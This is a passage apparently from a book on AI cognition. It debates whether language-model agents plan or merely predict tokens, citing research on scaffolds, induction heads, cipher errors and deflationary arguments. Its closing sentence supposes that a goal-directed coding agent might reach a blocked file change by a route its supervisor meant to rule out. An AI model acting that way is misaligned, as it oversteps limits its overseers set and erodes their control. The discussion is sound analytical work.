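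### Whether the model, the program or the system plans

When an orchestrator and its workers heat the tomato and throw it away, you could credit the model with the plan, because it produces every subgoal and action. The code contains nothing about tomatoes or microwaves, and much the same code can run a bug repair. A language model also needs a program, the sampling loop, to write a sentence, but nobody credits that loop with the sentence. It may therefore seem odd to credit a slightly larger loop with the plan.

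The sampling loop runs the same way whatever the text is about and however the model organises it, but the orchestrator's code ensures that coarse steps come before details and that every worker has a subgoal. It does this even for a model that would abandon the hierarchy without that code, as Gemma-4 almost always did on ALFWorld. The agent's behaviour is therefore hierarchical partly because of the orchestrator's code.

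How much the program and the model each contribute depends on the other, so the credit can't be divided into fixed shares either. On ALFWorld, switching from an orchestrator to search raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 0.84 to 0.92 but lowered Gemma-4's from 0.60 to 0.50.

It is more useful to ask who supplied each part of the plan, as with the architect and the builder.

| System | Who chooses the coarse steps | Who chooses the details | What makes the details follow the coarse steps |
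|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with its standard plan | The developers | The model | The model's response to the prompt |
| ReAct with the model's own plan in the prompt | The model | The model | The model's response to the prompt |
| Orchestrator with workers | The model | The model | The code, which gives each worker one subgoal |
| The million-step Tower of Hanoi run | The developers | The model, by applying a given rule | The code, which asks for one move at a time |
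| HiPER | The model | The model | Training, if the subgoals do guide the actions |

You could also say that the whole system plans. That is the best answer to the question of what produced the behaviour, but it can hide which part did the planning. When Jones copies moves between two grandmasters, the three together plan, but Jones only relays moves. The search design raises another difficulty because the system tries the fridge and the countertop and keeps the better result. It therefore compares alternatives, even if no part of it predicted which would work. On the strict definition, choosing this way is not planning, although the model may have predicted something when it wrote the candidates.

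Scaffolds that do the least to enforce a plan provide the best evidence of whether the model itself can plan. A worker that receives only "heat the tomato" will probably heat the tomato, which shows little about its ability to keep to a plan. In SWE-agent, the plan was in the prompt and the model could have ignored it. Deleting one phase from that plan changed what GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did, and the change had to come from how the models used the text.

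## When "next-token predictor" stops being an adequate description

GPT-5 mini reproduced fewer bugs after researchers deleted one phase from the plan in its prompt. It wrote its commands one token at a time with either plan, so "next-token predictor" is an accurate description but doesn't explain the difference. Whether the phrase rules out planning, as some people think, depends on what they mean by it.

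### Four claims in one phrase

"Next-token predictor" may refer to a model's output format, its pretraining objective, the mechanism it learned or the aim of its behaviour. "Aim" here means a result that the outputs tend to bring about even when circumstances change, rather than a wish.

| Claim | What it means | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The network gives a probability to every possible next token | True | True |
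| Objective | Training made the token that came next in existing text more probable | True | True only of the first stage |
| Mechanism | The network only recalls which words usually follow which | False of several networks that researchers have examined | No reason to expect it to become true |
| Aim | The output is what would probably come next in human text | Largely true | Only partly true, because training also favoured whatever earned the reward |

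People usually infer the mechanism from evidence about the format or the objective. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) describes a simple case where this goes wrong. Many models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story mentions an invented character called Marla Quint, such a head can supply "Quint" after the next "Marla", even if no training text contained the two words together. Induction heads form abruptly during training because they help with prediction, but the objective doesn't specify them. They are far simpler than planning, but they carry out a procedure rather than just recalling common word pairs.

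Further training changes a model's objective more than the format of its output. An early GPT model continued a request about the moon landing with another request, which was likely text but not a useful answer. After reinforcement learning on outcomes, a model favours text that earns the reward, but it was first trained to predict human text and may keep some habits from that training.

### Any planner can write one token at a time

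The probability of a whole sequence always equals the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The chain rule expresses the probability of a token sequence as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents this rule as the principle behind models that write one token at a time. The rule holds for every distribution over sequences, including the distribution of a perfect planner's outputs.

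Suppose such a planner knows three safe routes through a maze. It takes left-left-right half the time, and left-right-left and right-left-left a quarter of the time each. A program can produce the same routes move by move. It goes left first with a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. After one left, it goes left again with a probability of 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. After two lefts, only one route remains, so it goes right. The probability of left-left-right is therefore

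0.75 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.5

which is how often the planner takes that route. The same calculation works for any planner, so for every planner there is a next-token predictor that writes exactly the same plans equally often. It makes no more errors on long plans than the planner does, which is another reason why LeCun's argument about compounding errors can't rest on the format alone.

The format doesn't show that a system plans either. The probability of 0.75 reflects where the complete routes lead, but the program could have calculated it by following each route or looked it up in a table that someone else had compiled.

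The chain rule guarantees only that the right probabilities exist. A network still has to compute them, and training has to find parameters that let it. On star graphs with long branches, for example, the correct first node has a probability of 1, but models predicted it only after they had learned to trace the path in writing.

### Imitating chess masters and winning at chess

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, explains the change of aim with two imaginary chess programs. The first has learned from a database of grandmaster games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely choose. The second has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. Both receive a position and return one move, but in a position where most grandmasters go wrong, the first program plays the popular mistake and the second doesn't. McGoldrick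 argues that it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor, because it picks moves to win, not to match a record.

The comparison shows that two programs with the same format can have different aims, but not that the one with the better aim is planning. That program explored every game beforehand, so during play it only has to read off the result, like the lookup table for chess. The imitator might have to calculate, because grandmasters look ahead and the best way to predict their move in an unfamiliar position may be to look ahead too.

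| | Recalls a move | Works out where moves lead |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to imitate | Plays the usual reply in similar positions | Looks ahead to find what a grandmaster would find |
| Learned to win | Plays a stored best move | Searches for a winning line |

Only the programs in the right-hand column could meet the strict definition of planning. Reinforcement learning on outcomes moves a language model from the upper row towards the lower one, but the training method alone doesn't determine which column the model belongs in.

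You can test whether a program aims to win or only imitates players by giving it a game in which its side has already blundered five times. An imitator that learned from players of all strengths would most likely make a weak move, because a player with that record is probably weak. A program that aims to win would look for the best move available.

### The deflationary argument

Philosophers call a view deflationary if it denies that a system has the impressive abilities it seems to have. Applied to planning, the deflationary argument about language models runs roughly as follows:

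1. A model learns from text alone, and text contains words but not the things they refer to.
2. It therefore has no model of the world.
3. It does have a model of which words tend to follow which, and further training changes this only slightly.
4. When it writes something that looks like a plan, it is completing a pattern from human text.
5. Completing a pattern isn't choosing steps by their expected results, so the model hasn't planned.

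In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model's text can't rest on an intention to communicate or on any model of the world. They say that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contains only forms and never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They conclude that a language model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and that readers supply the coherence themselves. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and showed that the models had relied on them.

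The weakest step in the argument is from learning only from text to having no model of the world. The taxi model, which learned only from written routes, gives mixed evidence. The street map implied by its routes looked little like Manhattan, but researchers could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a clearer case, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes of the network's internal activity could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The network also played well after an opening move that was missing from its training games, so it wasn't just repeating those games. But some researchers think it chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, so an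 accurate record of the board isn't evidence of lookahead.

These cases don't affect the point that a model may well have no intention of sharing a thought with a reader. But that point matters less for planning than for conversation, because an agent can choose commands for their effect on a program without intending to tell anyone anything.

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that giving a model the words "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than telling it to make a deduction. Longer chains of reasoning also come from completing patterns, and nothing guarantees that they follow logically. A theorem prover is more trustworthy because the structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the argument. To trust a bare language model in the same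 way, researchers would have to find a mechanism inside it that does this too.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that a model is "just" a next-token predictor. He had earlier written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as" instead. His main concern is when words such as "belief" are appropriate. The bare network only returns probabilities, but he considers such words increasingly appropriate as developers build it into systems that take images, run code or control a robot.

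### How far training on outcomes changes the picture

Shanahan's earlier paper also concludes that training on human preferences leaves a slightly skewed model of human text. Before such training, the words "Boris Frump is a", about an imaginary politician, might be followed by praise or an insult. Afterwards, they might be followed by "well-known politician". In effect, the model has gone from predicting likely words to predicting which words are likely among those that raters would approve of.

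The same idea applied to successful outcomes has a surprising consequence. Let h be the text so far and x a possible next token. Among the continuations that end in success, the probability of x is

P(x | h, success) = P(x | h) × P(success | h, x) / P(success | h)

Suppose that in human text, 90% of bug repairs start with an immediate edit and 10% start with a search. Repairs pass the tests 10% of the time when they start with an edit and 90% of the time when they start with a search. Overall, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of repairs succeed, and half of these started with a search. Conditioning the prediction on success therefore raises the share of searches from 10% to 50%. A system that chose actions only to maximize success would search every time.

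The skew in this example is substantial, and it comes from P(success | h, x), the chance that a step will work out. Planners calculate quantities like this to compare steps. But training could also have given the model a habit of favoring steps that tend to work, so the formula doesn't show that the model predicts anything when it chooses. Even so, "likely human text" no longer describes the model's aim well.

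Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children began playing with it and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have changed the basic product to lubricate better, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further for their new uses. Someone who insists on the lowest level of description should also explain why they stop at tokens, since the network could equally be called "just a number cruncher".

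The argument about function was made mostly for training on human feedback, but it seems stronger for reinforcement learning on outcomes, where a checker rewards the new function directly. Like the chess comparison, the argument is about what the system is for, not how it works.

### Objectives and the mechanisms they produce

Several replies attack the assumption that a simple objective must produce a simple mechanism. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that by the same reasoning humans would be "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for having descendants. Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Evolution shaped the brain, and according to a prominent theory the brain then learns by predicting what it will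 sense next. Yet someone doing arithmetic thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. Alexander says that people who mistake the process that shaped a system for what goes on inside it are confusing levels.

Alexander illustrates a model's internal workings with how Claude predicts line breaks, which are tokens like any other. To judge whether the next word still fits on the line, Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral in six dimensions and compares such numbers by rotating the spirals, a method nobody could have guessed from the next-token objective.

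The comparison with evolution removes an objection to the claim that language models plan, but it isn't evidence that they do. Evolution selected animals for results, which foresight can improve, whereas pretraining may put much less pressure on a model to plan. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the two processes differ and don't claim to show that language models think. They object that people who say models "just" predict the next token often don't name the ability that is supposedly missing. Someone who doubts that models plan can easily name two, predicting outcomes and comparing them, which no experiment has yet clearly shown inside a language model choosing between plans.

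Kelly makes the point about levels more precise with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. A computational description states what problem a system solves, an algorithmic description states the representations and procedures it uses, and an implementation description covers the hardware or tissue. "Next-token predictor" is a computational description. Using it to describe the algorithm is like describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. Kelly also doubts that descriptions borrowed from human thought explain the algorithm, so on this view "planner" could be as misleading as "predictor". Such descriptions often lack mechanistic support and don't easily explain why a model fails when someone slightly rewords a familiar task.

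Descriptions at different levels can both be true. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a lower-level explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete and the lower-level one is better. Few people think that explaining your actions in terms of neurons shows you had no reasons for them. By the same logic, saying that an agent multiplied matrices doesn't compete with saying that it planned a repair. Saying that it repeated a repair from its training data does compete, because if repetition explains every step, there is nothing left for planning to explain. Deflationary explanations are therefore strongest when they name a specific alternative to planning.

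Millière and Buckner conclude in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that a model's design, objective, size and data often don't settle what it can do, so researchers have to study its behaviour and inner workings. Cappelen and Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), concluding that advanced models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject arguments from low-level details as the "Just an X" fallacy and argue from plain observations, such as that models answer questions and make suggestions. Such observations aren't enough to establish planning, because a system can recite a good plan that someone else made.

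Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about intentions, which on their account include plans for reaching goals. They find it natural to say that a coding agent believes something about the code, wants to meet the user's requirements and intends to carry out its current plan. But the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and small changes to a prompt can change what a model does. They consider this instability the most serious problem and leave open whether such agents have intentions. Getting the goal from someone else matters less for planning than for desire, because a builder can plan a house that someone else wants. Instability matters for both, since a plan that the model drops when someone rewords the request can't control many steps.

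### Errors that follow from predicting text

Describing a language model as a "next-token predictor" has also led to correct predictions that a more flattering description would have missed. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what mistakes to expect from a system trained to predict internet text. They expected models to do better when the correct answer was likely text, when the task was common and, to a lesser degree, when the input was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant to the answer.

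In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by moving each letter back 12 places in the alphabet. It gave a fluent but wrong answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

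| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common case | Accuracy, unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

A person who reverses a list follows the same steps whatever the words are. If you thought of GPT-4 only as a system that picks a procedure and carries it out, you would have no reason to expect a drop from 97% to 53%.

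In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with an early version of OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", for example, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. On acronyms, the difference was mainly in token use rather than accuracy. o1 formed them from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

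The planning problems with scrambled names offer some evidence about newer models. Scrambling hurt GPT-5 far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote longer reasoning, as o1 did on some rare tasks. This comparison is less controlled than McCoy and colleagues' tests, because scrambling changes the wording of the whole problem and not just the likelihood of the answer. The results suggest that unfamiliar text still makes problems harder for strong models, though the drop in accuracy can be small.

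### When a planning description does better

Whether "next-token predictor" is an adequate description depends on the purpose. A reasonable standard is that it becomes inadequate for a purpose when it fails to predict behaviour, or the effect of an intervention, that a planning description predicts correctly. This extends an objection by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues that people apply "it predicts the next token" to any output after the fact. Crediting a model with an ability, by contrast, has testable consequences. For example, if a model passes a test because it can work out what other people believe, it should also pass different tests of that ability.

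A fair comparison requires both descriptions to make testable predictions. Saying only that a model outputs one token at a time doesn't do this, because it is compatible with any behaviour. McCoy and colleagues offer a stronger version, that a model tends towards likely human text. The planning description is that the model represents a goal and chooses steps that suit it. Researchers have to derive predictions from both descriptions before they run the test, because afterwards they could stretch "likely text" or "goal" to fit almost any result.

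| Test | If the model writes likely text | If the model chooses steps to suit a goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode ciphers with likely and unlikely answers | Better on likely answers | No difference | GPT-4 and o1 did better on likely answers |
| Fill the history of a long addition with wrong answers | More new errors | No more errors than usual | More errors without written reasoning, but not when Qwen3 models reasoned in writing |
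| Scramble the names in planning problems | A large drop | Little change | A large drop for GPT-5, a small one for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Replace Haiku's planned rhyme with "green" inside the network | No definite prediction, since the text is unchanged | Earlier words change to suit "green" | Earlier words changed |
| Put the model's own plan in its prompt | It follows the plan | It follows the plan unless it finds a better way | Models broke most plans on three of four sets of tasks |

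Haiku's couplet is the clearest case where it is inadequate to describe the model as producing likely text. To predict what the change will do, you need to know which ending the network has represented, and you can't determine that from the visible text. This is evidence of planning only in the lenient sense.

The test with wrong answers is the language-model version of the blundering chess player example. Without written reasoning, the models behaved like the imitator and followed a record of mistakes with more mistakes. With written reasoning, the Qwen3 models behaved more like a program that aims to be right, so switching on a model's reasoning can change which description fits better. However, the task supplied the plan, so the result is evidence about what the models aim for, not about whether they chose the steps themselves.

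When an agent writes a plan and then doesn't follow it, that counts against describing it as either a next-token predictor or a planner. A predictor would usually follow the plan because texts that begin with a plan usually do, and a planner would usually follow it because it uses the plan to control its steps. Some departures were sensible, but repeatedly reheating a tomato did not help the agent get it to the garbage can. If neither description predicts what an agent does, calling it a planner is no better than calling it a predictor.

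A planning description can predict a system's behavior even if the system doesn't plan. If a lookup table stored a perfect chess move for every position, you could predict its every move by assuming that it looks ahead. Your predictions would fail only if you changed something the table wasn't built to handle, such as letting bishops move just one square. A planner that learned of the new rule would change its moves, while the table would keep giving the old ones. Accurate predictions under ordinary conditions therefore can't establish that a system plans, and researchers need interventions for which the answer couldn't have been stored in advance.

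"Next-token predictor" is an adequate description for an engineer writing the program that samples tokens. Someone who uses a model to decode unusual messages should remember that it may produce a likely sentence instead of the correct one. A person supervising a coding agent needs to predict other things, such as what the agent will do if it can't edit a file. If it is only repeating the usual order of a repair, it may stop or try the same edit again, but if it is choosing steps for their results, it may find another way to change the file, including one the supervisor meant to rule out.
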